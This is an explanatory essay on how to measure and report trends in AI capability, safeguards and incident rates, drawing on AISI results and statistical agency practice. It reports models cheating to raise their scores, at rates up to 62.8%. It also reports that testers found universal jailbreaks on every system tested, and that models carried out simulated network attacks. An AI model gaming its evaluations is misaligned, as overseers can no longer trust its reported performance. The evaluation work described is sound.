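| More capable models are hardly more resistant to attack (R² = 0.097) | Correlation across models |
| Bypassing one model's safeguards took about 40 times as much expert effort as bypassing another's | Comparison of two models |
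| Testers found a way past the safeguards of every system | Share of systems: 100% |

AISI's summary says that models complete apprentice-level cyber tasks half of the time "on average", which can be mistaken for an average across models. The line shows the success rate of the best model so far, averaged over tasks and repeated attempts, usually ten per task. A typical model among the 30 could score far lower.

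The maximum is a good choice for capabilities because someone planning a cyberattack would want the most capable model available, and weaker models don't make that one less useful. An average over all the systems tested could have fallen when AISI tested additional older and weaker models.

The best-so-far lines can rise by chance as AISI tests more models, but a rise from under 5% to over 60% on the same set of 11 self-replication tasks is much too large to explain that way. If 30 models of the same quality arrived in random order, about four would set record scores by chance, counting the first model (own arithmetic, from 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/30), and those records would be close together. AISI also warns readers not to make much of small differences between points.

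AISI's charts may make progress look slower than it was, because AISI places each model at its original release date even when it tested a later version. An improved version of an early model then appears too early on the chart, which raises the start of the line and flattens its slope.

### Why safeguards need a different statistic

For safeguards, the relevant figure is the *minimum* protection among sufficiently capable models, because attackers can choose which system to attack. If five firms have models capable enough to help build a weapon and four of them are well protected, an attacker will use the fifth. A best-so-far line for safeguards would rise as the most careful firm improved, even if another firm released an equally capable model with hardly any protection.

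Of all the findings, the comparison of two models is the least suited to showing a trend. AISI's testers looked for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. They needed 10 minutes to get answers that could help with biological misuse from one leading system, and more than 7 hours from another released six months later. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* describes this as a 40-fold increase in the time required.

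A comparison of two models is not enough to show that safeguards in general improved by nearly that much. AISI also compared two recent models from different providers and again found that the time needed for a jailbreak differed greatly. If the better-protected model in a pair had been released first, safeguards could have appeared to decline steeply over the same period. AISI acknowledges that progress can look rapid or very slight depending on the systems and types of misuse measured, and reports that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems.

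The share of systems found to have a universal jailbreak is already 100%, so it can't rise if safeguards get worse. It would also have stayed at 100% if the time needed to break every system had increased from minutes to weeks.

### How later results changed the findings

By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts and an attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). The finding in AISI's report that models still struggled with realistic multi-stage cyberattacks is therefore out of date.

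AISI then built a harder test called Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no planted route for an attacker. On 1 December 2026 it announced that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over the target in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) also cautions that the models faced no human defenders, that AISI had disabled their safeguards, and that a mistake in the network's router gave them an easier start than intended.

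All three models in that account come from OpenAI. AISI plans to test other companies' models too, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The missing results from those companies would matter a great deal for a count or an average across the industry, but they hardly matter for a maximum, since two models have already beaten the test.

AISI has also raised its estimate of how fast cyber capabilities grow. In the trends report, the length of task that models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months, and two later models exceeded that trend. Over a year, the first rate multiplies task length by 2.8 and the second by 5.9 (own arithmetic). Part of the difference may come from the period measured, because the newer estimate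 covers only progress since late 2024.

### When a best-so-far line goes flat

A best-so-far line cannot fall. If xₜ is the highest score among the models tested in round t, the line's new value is:

Mₜ = max(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

A line that tracks the highest score so far doesn't fall when later models score lower, even if a developer has withdrawn its most dangerous model or trained a capability out of the next one. Errors also persist, because a score that was high by chance remains the record until another model beats it.

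The line can go flat for reasons unrelated to the pace of AI progress. In the next example, a follower is always one round behind the leading developer, and the leader stops giving the testers access after the second round.

| Scores (own arithmetic) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developer | 40 | 55 | 70 | 85 |
| Follower | 25 | 40 | 55 | 70 |
| Best so far, both tested | 40 | 55 | 70 | 85 |
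| Best so far, leader absent from round 3 | 40 | 55 | 55 | 70 |

The line is flat in round 3 although both developers improved. It starts to rise again in round 4, once the follower passes the leader's last tested score, but it stays 15 points too low from then on. A reader who saw only the last row would conclude that progress had paused and then resumed.

AISI came close to this situation in September 2026. It tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements, but its director told a parliamentary committee that it had not had access to Anthropic's latest model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Anthropic had made that model, Claude Mythos 5.1, available only to organisations in the United States. The US government had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them.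 A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

AISI had already tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, so a best-so-far line could still have risen without Anthropic's model. The White House then reversed its position, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But he also said that a country reliant on another's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

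If every leading company withdrew, AISI could still test open-weight models, which anyone can download. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI found that recent open-weight models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. A trend line based only on open-weight models would therefore lag behind closed models by 4 to 7 months. If task length doubles every 4.7 months, the line would understate the longest task that models can complete by a factor of 1.8 to 2.8 (own arithmetic). This assumes that the gap stays the same, which is uncertain because it has recently narrowed.

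Scores also flatten when a test becomes too easy. By May 2026, two models were completing nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's limited cyber suite, even with a cap on how much text they could process. AISI said that without the cap, success rates would be too high to calculate a reliable task length. To interpret a flat stretch, readers need to know which developers were missing and how close the scores were to the maximum.

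### Counting firms that have reached a danger level

Some developers promise stronger precautions when a model reaches a set level of dangerous capability. Each firm chooses its own level and can move it between rounds, so a count of the firms that have reached theirs may not reliably show rising risk.

In the next example, an outside tester scores three firms' models on the same danger scale. Every score rises by 10 points, and every firm raises its own level.

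| Own arithmetic | Score, round 1 | Own level, round 1 | Score, round 2 | Own level, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 55 | 50 | 65 | 70 |
| Firm B | 55 | 60 | 65 | 70 |
| Firm C | 65 | 70 | 75 | 80 |

In the first round, only firm A has reached its own level. In the second round no firm has, so the count falls from one to zero while all three models become more dangerous. With a common level of 60, the count would have risen from one to three. Even the first-round count is misleading. It includes A and not C because A set a lower level, although C's model is more dangerous, so a reader might mistake the most cautious firm for the most dangerous one.

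A firm's testing methods can also change the count. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026), the press release for a large international expert assessment, says that "multiple AI companies" released models with stronger safeguards in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. It does not name the companies, say how many there were, or give a total for comparison. Because the count depends on what tests could not rule out, a better test might lower it by clearing a model that a cruder test could not, without making any model safer. A firm that ran no such test would not be counted.

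A common level would solve part of this problem, but AISI says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) that it does not seek to mandate requirements for developers. It adds that agreed best practice could later inform formal standards.

Outside testers can already measure all firms' models the same way. Gray Swan, an AI security company, measures how often models cheat to get a higher score instead of doing the task. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-6.2 Astra is also one of the two models that beat AISI's hardest cyber test. If its successor cheated 40% of the time, the maximum across all firms would not change, because Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate would still be higher.

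## When is the pooled figure the right one to use?

The pooled rate is the right figure for anyone who wants to know the risk in an average hour of agent use. If customers leave a dangerous developer for a safer one, they suffer fewer incidents, and that benefit is entirely a composition effect. A rate adjusted to show only changes within firms would leave it out.

Suppose two firms run equal hours and have rates of 10 and 2 incidents per million agent-hours, for a pooled rate of 6. A government then publishes safety ratings, and customers move until the safer firm runs 80% of the hours. Neither firm's own rate has changed, but the pooled rate falls to 3.6, a drop of 40% (own arithmetic). With fixed weights the rate stays at 6, so the ratings seem to have had no effect. Purchasing rules and insurance premiums can also move business to safer suppliers without making the other suppliers any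 safer.

The argument has some force even when every firm gets worse. In the earlier two-firm example, both firms' rates rose while the pooled rate fell from 6 to 5. The second round's 50 million hours produced 250 incidents, but would have produced 400 if the firms had kept their old shares.

But A's hours did not fall in that example, so perhaps no customers switched from A to B. The average hour became safer only because B ran all the additional hours. If B's new customers would otherwise have used A, their choice prevented incidents. If they would otherwise have used no agents at all, B's extra 30 million hours added 90 incidents to the total (own arithmetic), even though they lowered the average rate.

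### Three questions and three answers

The same example gives a different answer to each of three reasonable questions. The table assumes that A builds the most capable models.

| Question (own arithmetic) | Suitable figure | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How risky is an average hour of use? | Pooled rate | 6 | 5 |
| Are developers becoming more careful? | Rate with round 1 weights | 6 | 8 |
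| How dangerous are the most capable systems? | Firm A's own rate | 10 | 13 |

An insurer that covers a cross-section of users needs the pooled rate. A regulator deciding whether its safety rules are working inside companies needs a rate with fixed weights, although even that measures care imperfectly, because a firm that gives its agents harder jobs may have more incidents without being less careful. Someone worried about a catastrophe needs A's figures alone, because the other two rates average A with B and count minor and disastrous incidents equally.

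### Why arithmetic cannot settle the choice

Choosing between pooled and separate figures also requires knowing what caused the patterns in the data. Lindley and Novick (1981) made this point in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference* with an invented trial of 80 patients.

| Patients who recovered | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Women | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
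| Everyone | 20 of 40 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

Treated patients do better than untreated patients overall, but they do worse when men and women are compared separately. The treatment looks good in the combined figures because doctors gave it mostly to men, who recover more often with or without it. A patient should therefore refuse the treatment. Otherwise, as Novick later observed, a doctor would withhold it from anyone known to be a man or a woman but prescribe it when the patient's sex was unknown.

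Lindley and Novick then applied the same numbers to a farming example. Treated patients become a white variety of a plant, untreated patients a black variety, recovery a high yield, and men and women tall and short plants. The white variety does better overall but worse among both tall and short plants. In this case, though, the farmer should follow the combined row and plant white, because height is part of how the variety produces its yield. White plants grow tall three times as often as black ones, and tall plants yield more, so comparing only plants of equal height would ignore one of the white variety's advantages.

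Lindley and Novick explained the difference by asking which group in the data a new patient or plant resembles. They avoided the language of causation because they thought the concept poorly defined, a choice that Lindley came to regret, according to Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson’s Paradox*. Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causal reasoning, argues that causation is what separates the two stories. To measure the effect of one thing on another, he would split the data by a third factor if that factor meets two conditions:

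- it is not itself a result of the supposed cause;
- splitting by it blocks every "back-door" path, meaning a route that links cause and outcome through something that influences the cause.

Sex meets both conditions in the medical example. The treatment does not change anyone's sex, and sex influences both who receives the treatment and who recovers. Height fails the first condition because it depends on the variety.

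Whether to split AI incident data by firm depends on what the regulator wants to know. Suppose it wants to know whether a new monitoring tool prevents incidents, and cautious firms adopt the tool first. Hours with the tool will have fewer incidents even if the tool is useless, so the regulator should compare hours with and without it inside each firm. In this case the firm is like the patient's sex. If the regulator instead wants to know how its safety ratings affected incidents, the firm is like the plant's height, because the ratings affect which firm a customer uses. Splitting by firm would discard the effect the regulator is trying to measure.

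Pearl also shows that if an action makes an outcome more likely in every group, it must make it more likely in the whole population, provided that it doesn't change the groups' relative sizes. This is the causal counterpart of the rule that fixed weights prevent a reversal. Regulation can change the groups' relative sizes. Suppose a new safety rule lowers one firm's rate from 10 to 9 and another's from 2 to 1, but also forces the safer firm to raise its prices, and that firm's share of use drops from 50% to 20%. The pooled rate rises from 6 to 7.4 (own arithmetic). Both firms have become safer, but the rule has made the average hour of use more dangerous, and only the pooled rate shows this.

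Splitting the data more finely does not guarantee the right answer. Pearl describes a hypothetical study in which students who smoke get higher grades than those who don't. Among students of the same age, smokers get lower grades, but among students of the same age and family income, they get higher grades again. Comparisons of incident rates could also reverse with each split if an analyst divided the data by firm, then by type of work, then by customer. Sometimes neither the pooled nor the split data give the right answer, because an unmeasured factor still connects cause and outcome.

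Pearl's conditions apply to the effect of a particular action. Two rounds of an AI assessment differ in many ways at once, so an analyst has to specify which change they are interested in before applying the conditions.

### Two explanations for the same data

A regulator may receive the same figures whether users have moved to a safer firm or a safer firm has merely started reporting.

| Own arithmetic | Round 1 hours | Round 1 incidents | Round 2 hours | Round 2 incidents |
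|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 20 million | 200 | 20 million | 240 |
| Firm B | no report | no report | 20 million | 40 |
| Pooled rate per million | | 10 | | 7 |

One possibility is that B opened between the rounds, and customers who would have gone to A chose B for its safety record. In that case, the average hour of use did become safer, and the fall from 10 to 7 measures the improvement correctly. Without B, those customers would have used A, and 40 million hours at A's new rate would have produced 480 incidents instead of 280.

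In the other case, B is a cautious firm that was already running 20 million hours a year with 40 incidents and has only now joined the reporting scheme. Together, the two firms had 240 incidents in 40 million hours in the first round, or 6 per million hours. The true rate then rose from 6 to 7, while the published rate fell from 10 to 7. A matched comparison would use A alone and find a rise of 20%, close to the true rise of 17%.

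The publisher can find out which history is true by asking B how many hours it ran and how many incidents it had in the previous round. The hours alone would help. If B ran 20 million hours in round 1 but kept no record of incidents, the true rate rose unless B had more than 80 incidents, twice its later number.

### Wages over the business cycle

Economists have studied this conflict between pooled and individual figures most closely in wages. Average real pay (pay adjusted for inflation) in the United States seemed to vary little between booms and recessions, and economists devised theories to explain why. Solon, Barsky and Parker (1992), in *Measuring the Cyclicality of Real Wages*, argued that those theories might be unnecessary, because individual workers' pay had large swings that did not show up in the average.

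Average hourly earnings, which are total pay divided by total hours, behave like a pooled incident rate. Suppose two people work equal hours, one for $30 an hour and the other for $10. In a recession, the first takes a cut to $29 and the second loses their job. The average rises from $20 to $29, even though nobody received a raise.

Solon and colleagues avoided this problem by using the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which surveys the same people year after year. They measured how each person's real wage changed from one year to the next between the late 1960s and 1987, then estimated how those changes varied with unemployment. *How Important Are Composition Effects for Aggregate Wage Growth?* (Cline, Rich and Tracy, 2026) sets out the main estimates.

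| Group | Change in real wage growth when unemployment rises by 1 percentage point |
|---|---|
| Men in the survey | −1.40 points |
| Women in the survey | −0.53 points |
| Men and women combined | −1.16 points |
| Official average hourly earnings | −0.60 points |

The official average showed only about half of the response in individual pay. In 1975, unemployment rose by 2.9 percentage points. Growth in men's wages that year fell by about 5 points from its 1974 rate, while growth in the economy-wide average rose by nearly 1 point, according to the yearly data that accompany the 1994 version of the study.

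Average pay is the right figure for an employer who wants to know what an average hour of labour costs, because it includes the effect of who is in work. Measuring how a recession affects people who keep working requires tracking changes in each person's pay. Economists went wrong when they used the average to test theories about individual pay.

*Composition, Selection, and Aggregate Real Wage Growth* (Daly and Hobijn, 2016) later found the same pattern in 35 years of data from another US survey. *What's Up with Wage Growth?* (San Francisco Fed, 2016) reports that employers disproportionately dismissed low-paid workers during the recession of 2008 and 2009, which kept average wages up. In the expansion from 2002 to 2007, new full-time workers earned less than those they replaced, which held the average down.

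Nobody could have known the direction of the bias without data on individual workers. Recessions also hit construction and durable goods manufacturing, which pay well, and losing those jobs lowers the average wage. Barsky and Solon (1989), in *Real Wages over the Business Cycle*, considered this possibility and still concluded that, on balance, the statistics gave low-paid workers more weight in expansions. For AI developers, we don't yet have the data to determine the direction of the bias.

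Cline and colleagues agree that average pay responds less to unemployment than individual pay does, but dispute the reason. Using a survey covering 1984 to 2022, they attribute 95% of the difference to people who were in work at both dates and 5% to changes in who worked and for how long. A given percentage raise adds more to the average if it goes to a high earner, and high earners' pay barely responds to unemployment. The average would therefore look steadier than the typical worker's pay even if nobody lost or found a job.

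Their result depends partly on how they measure the business cycle. They use the gap between unemployment and its estimated natural rate. When they instead use the yearly change in unemployment, as the 1994 study did, changes in the workforce account for the entire difference. They argue that the gap is the better measure but accept that composition effects can be very strong when unemployment changes quickly, as it did at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

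A similar weighting problem affects incident rates even when the same firms report and their shares of hours stay fixed. Write vᵢ for firm i's share of all incidents in the first round. The percentage change in the pooled rate is then:

(R′ − R) / R = Σ vᵢ × (rᵢ′ − rᵢ) / rᵢ

Firms with many incidents therefore dominate the result. In the two-firm example, A's rate rose by 30% and B's by 50%, so the average increase per developer was 40%. If each firm's share of hours is held fixed, the pooled rate rises by only 33%, from 6 to 8, because A had 100 of the 120 incidents in round 1 (own arithmetic). A publisher that reports a matched comparison still has to choose between describing the average hour at continuing firms and the average continuing firm.

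### What a matched comparison leaves out

A matched comparison omits new entrants, which may be the most dangerous firms, since a new company could well have a capable model before it has an experienced safety team. Suppose the rate at continuing firms falls from 10 to 9, while a new developer with a rate of 40 takes a tenth of all use. The matched comparison shows a 10% improvement, but the pooled rate, which is the right figure for warning users, rises from 10 to 12.1 (own arithmetic).

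The matched comparison also leaves out firms that stop reporting because their results are bad, as some hedge funds seem to have done. Suppose A and B run equal hours, each with a rate of 10. A then improves to 8, while B worsens to 20 and stops reporting but keeps operating. The matched comparison and the pooled rate both fall from 10 to 8, while the true rate for the two firms rises to 14. The two published figures can therefore agree and both be wrong. If B had shut down its agents instead, 8 would have been the correct rate for the average hour, so a publisher needs to know whether a firm that stopped reporting is still operating.

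When the publisher can't find out what happened at B, it can still calculate how high B's rate would have to be to cancel the improvement. In this example that rate is 12, only a fifth above B's last reported rate, so the publisher has a weak basis for announcing progress. If B had run only 5% of the hours, its rate would have had to reach 48 (own arithmetic), and the improvement would be much more credible.

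Wage researchers face the same problem when people drop out of their samples. The US Current Population Survey can match a person's pay across a year only if they haven't moved. Cline and colleagues chose a survey that follows people when they move. They found that for each extra point of unemployment, pay growth fell by 1.12 points for people who changed employers and 0.49 points for those who stayed, though the estimate for stayers is imprecise. If people who move house also change jobs more often, a sample without them will make pay look steadier than it is.

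The longer a series runs, the less a fixed group of firms resembles the industry. If a quarter of the remaining original firms leave in each round, fewer than a third are left after four rounds. A publisher can compare each pair of neighbouring rounds and multiply the changes together, which includes new firms from their second round onwards. But this chained series measures only changes, so a new developer that arrives with a rate of 40 and stays there will never push it up.

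### When each figure misleads

| Figure | It misleads when |
|---|---|
| Pooled rate | people read it as a measure of developers' care while use is shifting between firms; a firm that was already operating starts to report; a firm that is still operating stops |
| Matched comparison with fixed weights | people want to know whether users are safer and users have changed firms; entrants are more dangerous than continuing firms; leavers get worse after their last report |
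| Rate for the leading developers | people apply it to ordinary use, most of which takes place elsewhere; a new leader is missing from the group; the group's members change between rounds |

A change in how thoroughly firms detect and report incidents can distort both the pooled rate and the matched comparison. The two are most likely to agree and be correct when the same firms report in both rounds, their shares of use hardly change, and they detect and report incidents as thoroughly as before. Few of these conditions are likely to last long in an industry that changes as fast as AI.

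## How can a trend be reported without naming the developers?

A publisher that holds every developer's data can make its comparisons before removing the names. Readers then learn how much rates changed within developers, and how much of the trend came from developers that joined, left or grew, without seeing any one developer's record. Agencies that publish statistics on jobs, pollution and aviation also have contributors that come and go, and many of their methods would work for AI.

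Suppose a publisher holds these records for four developers, with rates per million agent-hours.

| Own arithmetic | Round 1 hours | Round 1 incidents | Round 1 rate | Round 2 hours | Round 2 incidents | Round 2 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 10 million | 100 | 10 | 10 million | 130 | 13 |
| Firm B | 10 million | 40 | 4 | 30 million | 150 | 5 |
| Firm C | no report | no report | | 10 million | 20 | 2 |
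| Firm D | 5 million | 60 | 12 | no report | no report | |
| Pooled | 25 million | 200 | 8 | 50 million | 300 | 6 |

The pooled rate falls by 25%, although A and B, the only firms that reported twice, both got worse.

### Matched comparison and fixed weights

A matched comparison leaves out C and D. A and B together had 140 incidents in 20 million hours in round 1 and 280 in 40 million in round 2. That is 7 per million both times, so the 25% improvement disappears. But the rise in A's and B's individual rates is still hidden, because B has the lower rate and tripled its hours.

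Using fixed weights reveals the rise. If A and B keep their round 1 shares of half each, the rate rises 29%, from 7 to 0.5 × 13 + 0.5 × 5 = 9. With round 2 shares in both rounds, it rises 27%, from 5.5 to 7, so the choice of weights makes little difference here.

The publisher could print just three numbers: −25% for all contributors, no change for continuing firms, and +29% for continuing firms with fixed weights. Readers could then tell that the improvement came from changes in who reported and how much they ran.

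Both methods exclude C and D, so they can be too favourable if firms stop reporting when their results are bad. Fixed weights also go out of date. A firm that ran 1% of the hours in round 1 and 60% in round 6 would still count for only 1%.

### Chain-linking

A publisher can avoid outdated weights by comparing only consecutive rounds and multiplying the changes together. If the firms that reported in both rounds 1 and 2 had a combined rise of 20%, and a possibly different group that reported in both rounds 2 and 3 had a rise of 10%, an index that starts at 100 rises to 120 in round 2 and to 120 × 1.10 = 132 in round 3.

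The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) does this every month to estimate how many people work for American employers. *Impact of business births and deaths in the payroll survey* (Mueller, 2006) described its payroll survey as covering more than 400,000 business establishments. BLS takes the establishments that reported both this month and last month, calculates the growth in their employment, and applies that growth to last month's national estimate. For example, if employment at the matched establishments grew by 0.2%, an estimate of 150 million would become 150.3 million (own arithmetic), before an adjustment for businesses that opened or closed.

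Unlike a single matched comparison, chain-linking can leave a permanent error when a developer misses one round. Suppose two developers run equal hours and both begin with a rate of 10. One stays at 10. The other rises to 20 in round 2, doesn't report in round 3, and is back at 10 in round 4.

| Own arithmetic | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady developer | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
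| Other developer | 10 | 20 | no report | 10 |
| Chained index | 100 | 150 | 150 | 150 |

The index includes the second developer's rise but not its fall, so it stays at 150 after both firms have returned to their starting rates. The publisher can catch this by comparing round 4 directly with round 1, because both firms reported in those rounds.

BLS makes a similar check once a year. It replaces its estimate for March with a nearly complete count, drawn mostly from unemployment insurance tax records, which cover about 97% of the jobs in the survey's scope. It then spreads the correction evenly over the previous 11 months, assuming the error built up at a steady rate. The equivalent for AI would be to occasionally require every developer above some size to report, including those that had left the regular scheme.

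### How BLS handles firms that open and close

New businesses are the harder problem for BLS. The tax records that list them arrive 7 to 9 months late, and BLS then needs time to enrol them, so it can't collect data from a new firm until the firm is at least a year old. Closed businesses rarely report that they have closed, so BLS has trouble telling them apart from businesses that haven't answered.

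To deal with this, BLS first leaves closed businesses out of the matched sample, which in effect treats them as if they had grown at the same rate as surviving businesses. The estimate therefore includes some jobs that no longer exist, but in most months these roughly match the jobs created by new firms that the survey hasn't yet reached. BLS then forecasts the remaining difference with a statistical model fitted to several years of past records, and adds it to the estimate.

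A publisher of AI statistics shouldn't assume that developers joining and leaving the pool offset each other. Openings and closures nearly cancel out among hundreds of thousands of establishments, but with six developers there is no reason to expect the one that joins to resemble the one that leaves. There is also too little history to fit a model, so the publisher has to ask developers that join or leave for their actual figures.

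According to BLS's *Estimation Methods for Business Births and Deaths*, surveys that don't adjust for births and deaths in effect use continuing businesses to represent the rest, which can work for an average but not for a total. Similarly, a matched comparison of AI developers is better suited to estimating a typical incident rate than the number of incidents in the industry.

Another BLS rule would help with freak results. If a strike empties a factory, BLS takes the factory out of the matched sample, calculates growth from the others, and adds the factory back at the end. This keeps BLS from applying the factory's drop to businesses that the survey didn't reach. A body that estimates AI incidents for a whole industry from a few reporting developers would need the same rule for an event like Amazon's million mistaken reports.

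### Publishing the parts of the change

A publisher can report the effect of entrants and leavers instead of removing it. The result below comes from applying the three-part formula to the four developers above, with the first part split again to account for shifts in hours.

| Source of the change (own arithmetic) | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Rates at continuing firms | 9 − 7 | +2 |
| Shift in hours between continuing firms | 7 − 9 | −2 |
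| Entrants | 0.2 × (2 − 7) | −1 |
| Leavers | 0.2 × (7 − 12) | −1 |
| Whole change | 6 − 8 | −2 |

The first row would alarm a regulator, while someone choosing whether to use an agent at all might care only about the last.

Employment figures show how much business openings and closures can affect a total. A BLS table lists their net effect beside the yearly change in total employment. Employment fell between March 2001 and March 2002, and it would have fallen 30% further without the net gain from openings and closures. Between March 2007 and March 2008, as a recession was beginning, employment grew in the preliminary figures. But the net gain from openings and closures was 1.6 times the total increase, so employment would have fallen without it (own arithmetic).

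The main drawback for AI is that the parts can reveal an individual firm's rate when there are few firms. For example, anyone who knows that C is the only entrant can work out C's rate from the third row.

### A table of contributors

A publisher that can't release the breakdown can usually still say how many developers joined and left. The table for the same four developers would look like this.

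| Contributors (own arithmetic) | Firms | Share of round 1 hours | Share of round 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported in both rounds | 2 | 80% | 80% |
| Joined | 1 | | 20% |
| Left | 1 | 20% | |
| Changed their definition of an incident | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Readers can't tell from such a table whether entrants raised or lowered the rate, but they can use the shares of hours to calculate how far entrants could have moved it. The pooled rate in round 2 was 6, and the entrant's rate can't be below zero, so the continuing firms, with 80% of the hours, can't have had a combined rate above 6 / 0.8 = 7.5. If the entrant had run half of the hours, the limit would have been 12. Readers couldn't calculate either limit from the number of firms alone.

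Mergers and name changes can distort the table of contributors. In BLS records, a firm that changes its unemployment insurance number can look like one business that closed and another that opened. This error cancels out in BLS's forecast because the forecast uses only the net effect. It would remain in the table, which would list a renamed developer both among the firms that joined and among those that left. Each developer therefore needs an identifier that stays the same when its name or owner changes. The publisher can keep these identifiers private.

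A scheme that collects only incident reports should also ask developers that had no incidents to send a one-line statement saying so. Otherwise the publisher can't tell which of the developers that sent nothing belong in the table.

### Overlap rounds

When a definition changes, the publisher can count one round under both the old and the new version. Suppose it counts 50 incidents in round 1 and 55 in round 2, then adopts a broader definition and counts 121 in round 3. Incidents seem to have more than doubled in one round. If the publisher also applies the new definition to round 2 and finds 110, readers can see that the count rose by 10% under the old definition and another 10% under the new one. An index that joins the two series and starts at 100 in round 1 would rise to 110 in round 2 and 121 in round 3 (own arithmetic).

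Joining the series this way assumes that the incidents added by the new definition had been growing as fast as the others before the change. If there were almost none of them in round 1, the true rise from round 1 to round 2 under the new definition was from about 50 to 110, or 120%, and the joined index greatly understates it. An overlap round also takes more work, because staff have to classify each incident twice, and the publisher has to plan it in advance if the new definition is broader.

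The same approach works when a developer extends its monitoring to new systems. The developer can mark which incidents the old monitoring would have caught, and the publisher can calculate the trend from those alone.

### How the Toxics Release Inventory deals with new categories

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses another method, comparing only what facilities had to report throughout the period. Its Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) collects yearly figures from industrial facilities on the toxic chemicals they release or otherwise manage as waste, and the list of chemicals changes over time. EPA's *2021 TRI National Analysis* (2023) limited its trend graphs to chemicals that were on the list for the whole period, while its results for 2021 alone covered every chemical on that year's list.

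A year later EPA dropped this limit. According to EPA's *TRI Data Considerations*, the chemicals added since 2013 made up less than 0.1% of national releases, so EPA included all of them to simplify the graphs and make them easier to reproduce. The new chemicals could therefore hardly have affected the 21% decline in total releases between 2013 and 2022.

Total releases rose by 1% from 2021 to 2022. EPA's *Trends in Releases* (2024) attributes the increase to natural gas processing, where many facilities reported for the first time because the rules had expanded to cover them. In the following edition, EPA left that sector out of its ten-year chart and explained why in a note below it. EPA's *Air Releases* has the same note. The chart therefore compares the same sectors in every year, but individual facilities within them still start and stop reporting, so changes in who reports probably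 still affect the trend.

For larger changes, EPA has started new series. In 2000 it lowered the reporting thresholds for some chemicals and added others, so it used several baseline years, as it describes in *Making Year-to-Year Comparisons of TRI Data*. A new baseline prevents a false jump, but data from before and after the change can't be compared.

EPA's earlier rule could do harm if an AI publisher adopted it without checking how much of the total the new categories make up. New categories of AI incident tend to be added because something new has gone wrong. If California extended its definition to breaches that occur during testing, as OpenAI has proposed, a trend restricted to the old categories would leave out every event like the Hugging Face attack. The publisher would do better to show the trend with and without the new category and state that category's share of the total.

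EPA also measures how much late reports change its totals. Total releases for 2021 differed by 1.5% between the data it published and the same data a year later. A revision of that size to the 2022 figure could erase that year's 1% rise or more than double it (own arithmetic). Unlike an anonymous AI report, the inventory lets outsiders inspect the data for each facility, so they can repeat these calculations.

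### How to report a missing firm

All these methods need data from the firms concerned. When a firm refuses to report, the publisher can still calculate the lowest and highest values that the pooled figure could have had. If five of six firms average 40 on a scale from 0 to 100, the average for all six is lowest when the missing firm scores 0 and highest when it scores 100:

- lowest: (5 × 40 + 0) / 6 = 33.3
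- highest: (5 × 40 + 100) / 6 = 50

The economist Charles Manski developed the general theory of such *worst-case bounds*. If m is the average of the firms that reported, p the share of firms that are missing, and the scale runs from a to b, the overall average lies between:

(1 − p)m + pa and (1 − p)m + pb

*Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (Manski, 2003) shows that the data alone do not support a narrower range. The gap between the two limits is p × (b − a), or 100/6 ≈ 16.7 points in the example. Better tests of the other five firms would not reduce this gap.

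A publisher that prints 40 without comment in effect assumes that the missing firm also scored 40. Manski (2016), in *Credible interval estimates for official statistics with survey nonresponse*, describes how government agencies routinely publish single figures on a similar assumption, that people who don't answer a survey resemble comparable people who do. The usual margin of error doesn't account for the possibility that this assumption is wrong. For election polls, Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, propose a wider margin that does.

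If a firm is missing from both rounds, the bounds on the trend are wider than the bounds on either round's average. Suppose five firms rose from an average of 35 to 40 and the sixth reported in neither round. The six-firm average was then between 29.2 and 45.8 in the first round and between 33.3 and 50 in the second. The change could therefore be anywhere from −12.5 to +20.8, so the data don't show whether the average rose or fell (own arithmetic).

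An assumption can narrow the range. If the publisher assumes that the missing firm's score moved by no more than 10 points either way, the average must have risen by between 2.5 and 5.8 points. But readers then have to believe the assumption. Manski calls this trade-off the "Law of Decreasing Credibility" and adds in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice Under Uncertainty* that better data can ease it. A publisher can let readers choose by printing the range with no assumption first, then the narrower range and the assumption behind it.

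### If the missing firm is a frontier developer

How much a missing firm matters depends on which statistic readers need. Suppose the five firms that reported scored 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, where a higher score means more risk.

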